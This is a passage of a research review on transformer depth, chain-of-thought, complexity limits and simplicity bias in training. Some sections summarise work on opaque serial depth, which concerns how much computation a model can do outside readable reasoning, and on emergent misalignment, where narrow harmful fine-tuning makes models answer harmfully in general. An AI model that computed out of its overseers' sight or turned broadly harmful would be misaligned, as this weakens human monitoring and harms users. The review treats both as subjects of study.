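London and Kanade summarise results by Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately by Li and colleagues, showing that transformers that may write a polynomial number of reasoning tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. For networks with a fixed number of bits per number, this is a proved gain, because without those tokens they are limited to AC0, which is smaller than P. Log-precision networks are limited to TC0 without the tokens, so they gain only if TC0 is also smaller than P, as nearly everyone expects.

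Pause tokens are filler symbols, such as "...", that developers add to a model's input. The network processes them all in parallel, so none of them carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, but they do provide more room for computation. London and Kanade showed how to make each pause token represent a gate or a wire in a circuit. Two transformer layers simulate each level of the circuit. The first copies values along the wires, and the second computes the gates. With polynomially many pause tokens, log-precision transformers can solve every problem in TC0, and fixed-precision transformers can solve every problem in AC0. Fixed-precision transformers provably cannot do this without pause tokens.

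However, London and Kanade also proved that pause tokens cannot replace layers. For any number of layers, there is a larger number that lets a fixed-precision transformer solve problems the shallower one cannot, even when both have polynomially many pause tokens. In the cup example, pause tokens could hold more intermediate results, but a network with only enough layers for nine rounds of merging still could not perform a tenth.

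Experiments are broadly consistent with this. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on parity, and the networks learned it with pause tokens but apparently could not without them. They also recount two earlier experiments on language models. Goyal and colleagues pretrained a model to use up to 50 pause tokens before answering, and its scores on common-sense and mathematics questions rose. Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots, and it did worse than with the reasoning. But that model had not been trained to use dots, so its failure is weaker evidence about depth than the proof is.

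### Problems without a known shortcut

The tree works for shuffles because the network can combine any two adjacent shuffles without first computing the result of the earlier ones. Many computations have no known shortcut of this kind. Rule 110, for example, repeatedly updates a row of cells that are each on or off, using eight rules that set a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's state many steps later seems to require computing the steps in order, and a fast parallel method for this would give fast parallel methods for every problem in P.

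Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that such problems are common in machine learning. They hypothesize that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. In their Sudoku example, a solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, while each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy batch.

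Sudoku illustrates the limit of a fixed number of layers well but does not prove it. A standard puzzle has only 81 squares, so theorems about growing inputs do not apply to it, and an enormous lookup table could solve it in very few steps. Sudoku on ever larger grids is NP-complete, so solving it probably takes an exponential amount of computation. Liu and colleagues exclude such problems from the main scope of the hypothesis because the total amount of computation is the bottleneck.

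Their formal definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "serial". A problem is inherently serial if no polynomial-size circuit with depth bounded by a power of log n can solve it. By this definition, the cup task is parallel. They propose that cellular automata such as Rule 110, the motion of many bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering are serial, and they prove a theorem for certain decision problems. The argument assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial, which is another unproved conjecture. It also concerns only the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most instances that occur in practice or give a good enough approximation.

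### Measuring the depth of unwritten computation

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure that gives each model a number, whereas complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without end. They treat the model as a circuit whose wires carry numbers. A gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or apply a function to a single number. They mark the points a person can read, usually the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

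The measure uses the shallowest circuit, so a slow layout does not inflate it when a parallel shortcut exists. The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of parameters, which excludes huge lookup tables. A table for the cup task would need 120^1,024 entries, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the network as its designers laid it out. One of their examples is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

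- The first hidden layer needs one multiplication and one non-linear step, for a depth of 2.
- The second performs its multiplications in parallel, adds four products in two rounds and applies a non-linear step, for a depth of 4.
- The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, at the longest text each accepts. The smallest model's bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text adds only 8. Just adding up 4,096 products takes 12 rounds, so these figures do not represent thousands of steps of reasoning.

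Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates the bound automatically, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the manual ones. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for a Gemma model with a similar number of active parameters. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth. But the one they tested has 28 layers and the Gemma model has 48, which could account for much of the difference.

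### What counts as readable

The measure depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests for a given point: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information there, and whether training mainly pushed that information towards imitating human writing or looking good to people. Both require judgement, and heavy reinforcement learning could weaken the case for counting a chain of thought as readable.

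In a 2026 proposal, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sets a more mechanical standard. The model must have learned in pretraining to produce text, or other data that people understand, at the point in question. Almost all the tokens it can output there must get their meanings from that pretraining. The model must not have been modified to treat the tokens as a code for another kind of data, such as its own internal states. Training must not send gradients back through the tokens, because that would tune them like ordinary hidden numbers. Redwood also replaces the polynomial limit on circuit size, which is hard to apply to a single network, with a cap of 10^26 gates.

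Ordinary reinforcement learning does not change Redwood's measure, even if a harsh length penalty makes the chain of thought illegible. This is a serious weakness in a measure of how much a person can follow, and Redwood recommends using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability. The same property helps separate the three routes, because the measure depends on the architecture and not on the effects of reward.

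Redwood gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth}\approx \text{layers}\times\left(4\lceil\log_2\text{width}\rceil+\lceil\log_2\text{text length}\rceil+17\right)$$

For 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens, this is 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, while doubling the text length adds only 100. Redwood's calculation allows different gates from the Gemma calculation, so their figures are not directly comparable. On Redwood's scale, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model of that kind had more than twice as much.

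### Designs that raise the limit

Some designs let a network continue a computation without writing anything readable. A looped transformer passes its hidden numbers through the same layers several times, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. In latent reasoning, as in Meta's COCONUT, the model feeds its final hidden numbers back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If the 9,300-deep model took 1,000 latent steps, its opaque serial depth would be about 9.3 million. It could apply the shuffles one at a time and write down only the final order.

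Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how the bound grows with the number of layers L, the text length T and the width D. In this table, C is the number of latent reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable reasoning | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers, which pass a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Latent reasoning | L × C × (log T + log D) |
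| Unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent layer adds depth only if its steps have no parallel shortcut. Liu and colleagues classify both ordinary transformers and Mamba, a design that updates a hidden state from token to token, as unable to solve inherently serial problems. Mamba's updates are linear in the hidden state, so a circuit can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results the same way, much as it can with shuffles.

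By Redwood Research's standard, a model can also summarise its work, store notes or exchange messages with other models without increasing its depth, as long as it does so in text. If it stores or sends hidden numbers instead, the depth grows with the longest chain of such exchanges. Redwood notes that OpenAI's Astra has a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but Redwood says public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant cause.

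### Expressible but not learned

Proofs about circuits, like the volume results in the last section, do not show which solutions training will reach. Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Algorithmic Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, study this question in transformers with infinitely wide layers, which can represent functions of any complexity. They count an algorithm as captured if a network that has learned it on small problems needs only a few more examples to handle larger ones, with the number of extra examples growing with the logarithm of the problem's size.

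In experiments with ordinary finite transformers, sorting and a simple search task appeared to meet this standard. Finding the shortest path through a network of points did not, and neither did finding the minimum cut, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates two points. For both of these tasks, the number of extra examples grew faster than the size of the problem.

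Davidovich and Ringel also proved that these infinitely wide transformers cannot capture an algorithm whose running time must grow much faster than the cube of the input length. That bound does not explain the failure on shortest paths, because finding them takes only linear time on their sparse graphs. They acknowledge that a full explanation needs a finer account of the bias. Networks with 40 layers failed, as did networks with four, which suggests that the main obstacle was training's inability to find a solution, rather than a shortage of layers.

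## Experiments on whether training favours simple functions

Researchers can use small networks to test directly which solutions training reaches. If a network has only a few inputs, they can list everything it computes, try millions of random weight settings, or replace gradient descent with another method. Many of these papers attribute simple solutions to "architectural bias". The term usually refers to a soft preference that comes from how an architecture turns weights into functions, which this report classes as a training bias rather than an architectural limit.

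### Drawing weights at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a string of 128 bits specifies the network's output for every input, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times, without training the network, and counted how often each function appeared.

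Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The counts fitted a law that gives the r-th most common function a probability of 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1.1% for the most common one. The common functions were simple according to Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from file compression that counts how many new patterns appear as a program reads through the 128 bits.

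Because this design has no loss and no optimiser, it isolates the part of training bias that comes from the initial weights and the shape of parameter space. It supports the volume argument for small networks. To draw conclusions about trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD picks almost at random among the weight settings that fit the data. They also had no good way to test whether weakening the preference for simplicity would hurt performance.

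In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the spread of the initial weights in a ten-layer network whose non-linear step was the tanh function. When the initial weights of such a network are large, its output becomes very sensitive to small changes in the input, and random draws of the weights produce more complicated functions. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with a small spread of initial weights made far fewer mistakes than networks with a spread eight times as large. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

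The networks with large weights were still strongly biased towards simple functions, with their simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias was not enough to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If every function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and each level of complexity has the same total probability. If the bias is only half as strong, 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 are together 2^25 (about 34 million) times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

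Mingard and colleagues also roughly predicted what SGD would find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability from random draws by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. For several targets and training set sizes, the result was close to the distribution that SGD produced, so in this small system SGD behaves much like random sampling.

The 2023 preprint of the same work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, reports that image classifiers also made more errors when their initial weights were larger, but these networks were too big for the researchers to calculate the prediction. Changing the initial weights also changes both which functions random draws produce and how SGD moves through parameter space.

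### Fitting data without gradient descent

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, replaced gradient descent with a "guess-and-check" method that draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. On small training sets, the resulting networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD. This suggested that good generalisation does not depend on any special property of gradient descent.

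Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained 2,000 small image classifiers by each method to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. With the initial weights that Chiang and colleagues had chosen, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard choice of initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check's accuracy hardly changed.

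The original weights were too large. Large weights give extreme outputs, so the loss falls almost to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient then nearly vanishes and SGD stops improving. Scaling up a layer's weights does not affect guess-and-check in these networks, because it multiplies both class scores by the same amount, so the larger score stays larger.

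Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD improved almost all of them on new images. Part of SGD's advantage may come from reward pressure rather than a bias of the optimiser, because the two methods stop at different scores. Guess-and-check accepts any network with no training errors, while SGD keeps lowering a loss that rewards confident answers.

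Guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. A random labelling of n images into two classes is right with probability 2^(−n), so 32 images would take about four billion guesses. Peleg and Hein used no more than 32. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 images and ten classes with a method from physics. Their program changes a few weights at a time and makes moves to frequently visited accuracy levels progressively less likely. They estimated how many weight settings have each accuracy from how strongly the program had to discourage moves to that level. They then used these estimates to find the most common test accuracy among all networks with a perfect training score.

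The networks in this experiment had at least about 76,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1. The table gives test accuracy for the basic version.

| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
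| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as data accumulate. This would explain why earlier experiments with very small and with larger training sets disagreed. But the conclusion depends partly on how one measures the gap between random sampling and gradient descent. Measured as a ratio of errors, the gap grew on the digits, where random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

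Results on network size also conflict. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks improved under SGD but not under guess-and-check, which suggests that the improvement comes from the optimiser. Extra depth generally hurt guess-and-check and either hurt SGD or made little difference, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, wider networks did better under random sampling in most cases, and extra depth had mixed effects. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth.

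Random sampling can nevertheless generalise well, given enough data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved this for networks with continuous weights, extending an earlier theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues about narrow networks inside wide ones. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a randomly chosen network of width W and depth D that fits them has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n after n examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the large network has about 10 million weights, but wdWD is only 300,000. Simplicity here means the size of the smallest network that explains the data, not compressibility. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not rule out a further advantage for gradient descent.

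### Changing the network

A network's preference for simple functions depends on its components. *Neural Redshift* (2024), by Damien Teney's group, reports that Chiang and colleagues' result holds with a different loss function but disappears in an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions, where random weights that fit the training data no longer generalise. The group's explanation is that ordinary networks also have low-loss solutions that generalise poorly, but random sampling rarely finds them.

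*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (July 2026) describes a search by Teney, Jiang and colleagues for better inductive biases in transformers. They replaced two standard non-linear functions with adjustable curves: the one applied to each neuron's output, and the one that turns attention scores into weights. They tuned the curves on held-out data, using the same curves in eight copies of a model with different random starts. They then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch, so any improvement had to come from the architecture and not from weights left over from the tuning.

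On four-digit addition, the new models learned two to three times as fast as the standard transformer. On some other tasks, they generalised where the standard transformer only fitted its training data. The gains rarely carried over from one algorithmic task to another, and a design tuned for one often did worse than a standard transformer on the next. On English text and computer code, the improvements were small but transferred much better. The study measured learning speed and accuracy but not the complexity of the learned functions, so it shows that architecture can change training bias but not that a stronger preference for simplicity causes the gains.

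Comparisons of transformers with other networks often use sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found that, with random weights, transformers are more likely to compute low-sensitivity functions than LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

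Sensitivity and description length can rank functions very differently. The parity of seven bits can be computed in one line of code, but flipping any bit changes the answer, so its sensitivity is the highest possible. A function that gives the same answer on all but 20 arbitrary inputs has low sensitivity, but describing it takes a long list of those exceptions. Parity, the earlier example of a rule that is hard to learn in small steps, therefore helps separate the two measures.

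In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and plain multilayer networks on hidden parities. Each input had d bits, and the label was the parity of a fixed but unknown half of them. With d = 16, which gives 65,536 possible inputs, both kinds of network learned the rule perfectly from 8,000 examples, although memorising those examples would have fitted the training data equally well. Training can therefore favour a short rule over memorisation even when the rule is highly sensitive to changes in its input.

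The two networks differed on longer parities. With 80,000 examples, the plain network could reliably learn parities with d = 22. At d = 18, the transformer's accuracy on new inputs was 50.1% after 10,000 updates, no better than guessing, but perfect after 100,000. Paren's training records show that in the shorter run the transformer had not learned even its training examples. A researcher who looked only at the test score might have mistaken slow optimisation for a limit of the architecture.

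When Paren deliberately made some labels wrong, the transformer still learned short parities, while the plain network often memorised the wrong labels. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the comparison does not isolate that bias. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and a different learning rate. Unlike the plain network, it was also trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons) and weight decay, both of which discourage memorisation.

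Measures of simplicity also disagree in large trained models. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) smoothed the non-linear steps in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. As they increased the smoothing in one version of CLIP, an established measure based on how much the output varies between two images stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. A new measure divides the model's response to broad, gradual changes in an image by its response to fine detail. This ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, indicating a much simpler model. Chang and colleagues argue that output variation cannot distinguish a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs.

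### What networks learn first

Researchers have also looked for a preference for simple functions in the order in which networks learn. As Paren recounts, Nakkiran and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained with SGD first behave like a linear model and then learn increasingly complex functions. Arpit and colleagues had reported in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise.

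The order in which a network learns patterns does not by itself show whether reward pressure or a training bias is responsible. A simple pattern usually applies to many examples, so learning it lowers the loss more than memorising one exception does. Reward pressure would then be enough to make the network learn it first. To show a training bias, an experiment would have to use a simple and a complicated pattern that lower the loss equally and differ only in complexity.

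Grokking happens in the opposite order, with a network first memorising its training data and only much later beginning to answer new questions correctly. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to complete tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed maximum. On a division task, the network reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training examples within 1,000 updates, but took about a million to do so on the rest of the table.

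In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. Their transformer added numbers modulo 113 by turning them into rotations and combining the angles. This mechanism formed gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped only near the end, as training removed the memorised answers.

Much of the preference for simple functions in these experiments came from weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so it is reward pressure. Some optimisers, including the AdamW method that Paren used for transformers, shrink the weights in a separate step. Weight decay is then closer to a training bias, although the developer still chooses its strength.

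The amount of training data can determine whether memorising or calculating the answer requires smaller weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a circuit that memorises needs squared weights totalling 2 for each training example, while a circuit that calculates the answer needs a total of 1,000 regardless of the number of examples. The memorising circuit then has the smaller total only when there are fewer than 500 examples. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) based their account of grokking on this kind of trade-off in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They predicted that a network that has already grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on a small enough data set, and they observed this in experiments.

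A penalty on weights can explain where training ends up but not how long it takes. Explaining the delay in grokking requires a further assumption that the calculating circuit incurs a smaller penalty but takes longer to form. Grokking also sometimes happens without weight decay, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. Pakman and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied grokking with a related method of counting weight settings. Zhang and colleagues compare memorisation to a glass, which forms quickly and then settles very slowly into a more stable state.

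### Adding a penalty for complexity

A small weight can be more complex than a larger one. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.1, which is 1/10, and 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000. The second number is smaller, so weight decay penalises it less, but it takes longer to write down. A single very precise weight could even encode a whole memorised text.

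They instead minimise |H| + |D:H|, following the principle of minimum description length (MDL). The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the network, including its connections and the fractions used as weights. The second is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the network, which is equivalent to the usual loss. A more complicated network is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the network.

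To test this, the researchers started with networks that already solved each task perfectly, or as nearly as they could check. One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of matched brackets, and another used a tiny fragment of English. An evolutionary search then changed the networks and kept those with the best scores. The table shows how far the final loss on new strings exceeded the theoretical minimum.

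| Penalty | Matched brackets | Fragment of English |
|---|---|---|
| Description length (MDL) | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Absolute size of weights (L1) | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Squared size of weights (L2) | 10.7% | 21.0% |
| None, apart from a cap on network size | 15.1% | 39.4% |

Without the MDL penalty, the search replaced a correct solution with a worse one because it fitted chance patterns in the training sample. For the English fragment, the MDL search shrank the network's description from 870 bits to 414. The experiment shows that simplicity can be a reward pressure and that its effect depends on what the penalty measures.

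Ordinary gradient descent does not always preserve a simple solution. Abudy and colleagues trained the bracket network with gradient descent, starting from the correct weights. Its excess loss on new strings rose from 0.8% to only 1.0% with no penalty, but to 5.0% with the L1 penalty and 4.4% with the L2 penalty. They could not test MDL this way because description length changes in jumps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. The experiments also do not show that MDL would find the correct networks from a random start.

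### Narrow training with broad effects

In one case involving language models, the simpler solution may be the more dangerous one. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* later reported the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on other harmful data. A rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors, was enough to produce it. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, that means training 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

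A model trained on bad medical advice often becomes harmful in general, though it could learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave as before. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. For comparison, they needed a model that was harmful only on medical questions, which ordinary fine-tuning did not produce. They trained such models by adding a penalty for any change in answers on other subjects, a method they describe in their research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

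The researchers then compared the two solutions in several forms, including rank-1 adapters and steering vectors (fixed lists of numbers added to a model's internal state), and found that the general solution was more efficient and more stable. They measured efficiency by how low a loss a solution reached on the bad medical advice for a given size of parameter change, and stability by how little the loss rose when they disturbed those parameters.

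These measures concern parameter size and tolerance to error, not the length of a rule in words. "Be harmful" is also a shorter rule than "be harmful about medicine", but the experiment does not test whether that is the reason. A commenter under the research update suggested that a change of personality applies to every input, whereas a conditional policy must first learn to link the input to the behaviour. That is plausible, but Soligo and colleagues found steering vectors with narrow effects, even though a steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the subject. The model's later layers can evidently make this constant addition affect behaviour only for some subjects.

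Narrow solutions exist, so an architectural limit can't explain why models learn the general one. It is harder to tell whether reward pressure or a training bias is responsible. Reward pressure favours the general solution if it reaches a lower loss or if fine-tuning penalises large parameter changes. If the two solutions score equally, gradient descent may still find the general one first because it needs a smaller change from the starting point, which would be a training bias. What counts as a small change also depends on the concepts a model learned in pretraining, so this may be a salience prior as much as a simplicity prior.

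Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a single general solution. Before harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test question was from the average of the training data. After fine-tuning, questions nearer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 questions at the best-performing layer, so individual answers are harder to predict.

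The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, the rate of harmful answers fell by 52.5% on average. They also compared the directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the models' internal states. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04.

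These results are evidence against the idea that training switches a model from good behaviour to bad on all questions at once. They are compatible with a weaker version of Soligo and colleagues' claim, in which bad behaviour that spreads to similar questions is easier to learn than bad behaviour confined to medicine. But distance from the training data may not be the cause. For three of the four data sets, open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the training data, and they may also leave more room for harm because they allow more freedom in the answer.

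## Experiments on whether networks use the depth they have

Mallen suggested that SGD might favour shorter chains of computation. If so, speed would be a training bias as well as an architectural limit. A clean test would train a network with room for both a shallow and a deep solution that score equally, and check which one training finds. More often, researchers have measured how much each layer matters in a network that is already trained.

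### Residual networks and short paths

Most deep networks, including transformers, have residual connections. With y for the running total and f for the correction that a block adds to it,

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

A signal can pass through any block or skip it, so a network of n blocks contains 2^n paths of different lengths.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks from a trained 110-layer image classifier with 54 residual blocks. Removing almost any single block made no noticeable difference, whereas removing any layer from an ordinary 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deletion mostly destroys long paths. Removing ten blocks leaves about 10% of the paths that pass through ten blocks, but only about 0.04% of those that pass through 27. Yet the error rose only modestly, which suggests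 that the classifier relied on short paths.

The training signal also came mostly from short paths. Gradients shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks they passed through, and almost all of the total gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. Veit and colleagues trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks for each batch, which kept most paths that short. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that could easily be chance.

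This could plausibly bias training towards shallow computation, but the task may not have needed 110 layers. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel residual functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42% on the same images, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters.

### Low rank and minimal depth

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Effective rank also takes account of their strengths:

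$$\rho=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where p_i is the i-th direction's share of the total strength. Suppose that a layer passes one direction at full strength and another at half strength, giving an effective rank of 0.64. Ten such layers in a row pass the second direction at 1/1,024 of its original strength, and the effective rank falls to about 0.008.

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) found in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that deeper networks represent data with lower effective rank, both before and after training. Some of their networks were purely linear. Adding linear layers to such a network does not change which functions it can compute (if no layer is too narrow), so depth could affect only which solution training found. The pattern appeared with every optimiser they tried, and even when they drew 100,000 random networks and kept the best, so it comes at least partly from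 the shape of parameter space rather than from gradient descent.

Low rank and few computational steps are different properties. Copying the input unchanged, for example, has full rank but takes no computation. A low-rank bias would work against long computations only if the computations had to carry many independent pieces of information through every layer. Residual connections weaken even that effect, because they carry the input past each layer.

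Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured depth more directly. They defined effective depth as the first layer where nearly every training example lies closest to the average of its own class. On a set of small photographs, networks with eight or more hidden layers all had an effective depth of about seven.

They also made the task harder by corrupting labels. In a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the effective depth rose from 5 with correct labels to 10 when 2% of the labels were random. A soft speed prior would produce this pattern, because it favors shallow solutions but allows deeper ones when they are needed to score well. Reward pressure would also produce it, because a network that separates the classes early can use its later layers to make its answers more confident, which lowers the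 loss further.

Weight decay is another confounder, since Galanti and colleagues used it throughout. In *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues show that training with both SGD and weight decay pushes weight matrices towards low rank, especially with small batches and high learning rates.

### Shortcuts for step-by-step tasks

An automaton moves between a fixed set of states as it reads a sequence of inputs. The row of five cups is one example, with a state for each order of the cups. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of up to 16 layers to track 19 automata through 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind.

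The networks had fewer than the 100 layers needed to apply one input per layer, so they must have used shortcuts. The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent can find shallow solutions, but not that it favors them when deeper ones are also possible.

The shortcuts were less reliable outside the training distribution. To find the parity of a string, the transformers apparently counted the ones and then checked whether the total was odd. They made more mistakes on counts that were rare in training, and their accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings. A recurrent network remained perfectly accurate, as did transformers trained to write out each state and pay more attention to recent text.

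Networks with more layers do not necessarily learn the deeper of two shortcuts. The tree of merges described earlier needs more layers as the sequence grows. A network that uses it can be recognised because the stretch of input that affects a given position grows exponentially from layer to layer, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports 36 training runs at each of three depths (4, 8 and 12 layers) on shuffles of five objects. No run produced anything like the tree. Most runs at each depth (33, 28 and 31 respectively) were "parity-first", where parity is whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. This could reflect a preference for shallow computation, but the tree may also be hard to learn.

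*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) comes closer to a clean test. It describes looped transformers that were trained to follow chains of up to 40 relations between entities and also did well on chains of 80. But when the researchers swapped in hidden states from other examples, they found that the networks had learned to guess the answer mainly from the last few relations. This shortcut fails if each relation permutes the entities, because the answer then depends on the whole chain. Training found the shallow solution when one was available, but that solution was also simpler and probably easier to learn, so the result does not isolate a preference for speed.

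### Which layers language models use

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B as it processed school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed much of what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers less and hardly affected predictions for later tokens, but it mattered just as much for the current token. The second half was therefore adjusting next-token probabilities rather than producing results for further computation.

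They also tried to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative position matched best, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports similarly weak late layers in most of the protein models it covers, so the pattern also occurs outside human language.

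How much depth counts as "used" depends on the measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared Qwen models with 28 to 64 layers. One measure marks the point where layers stop erasing earlier features and start strengthening them. In the largest base model, on school mathematics, this point came 73% of the way through the layers. Two other measures use the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to each intermediate layer, and mark the point where the resulting predictions come close to the final ones. These gave 91% and 94%.

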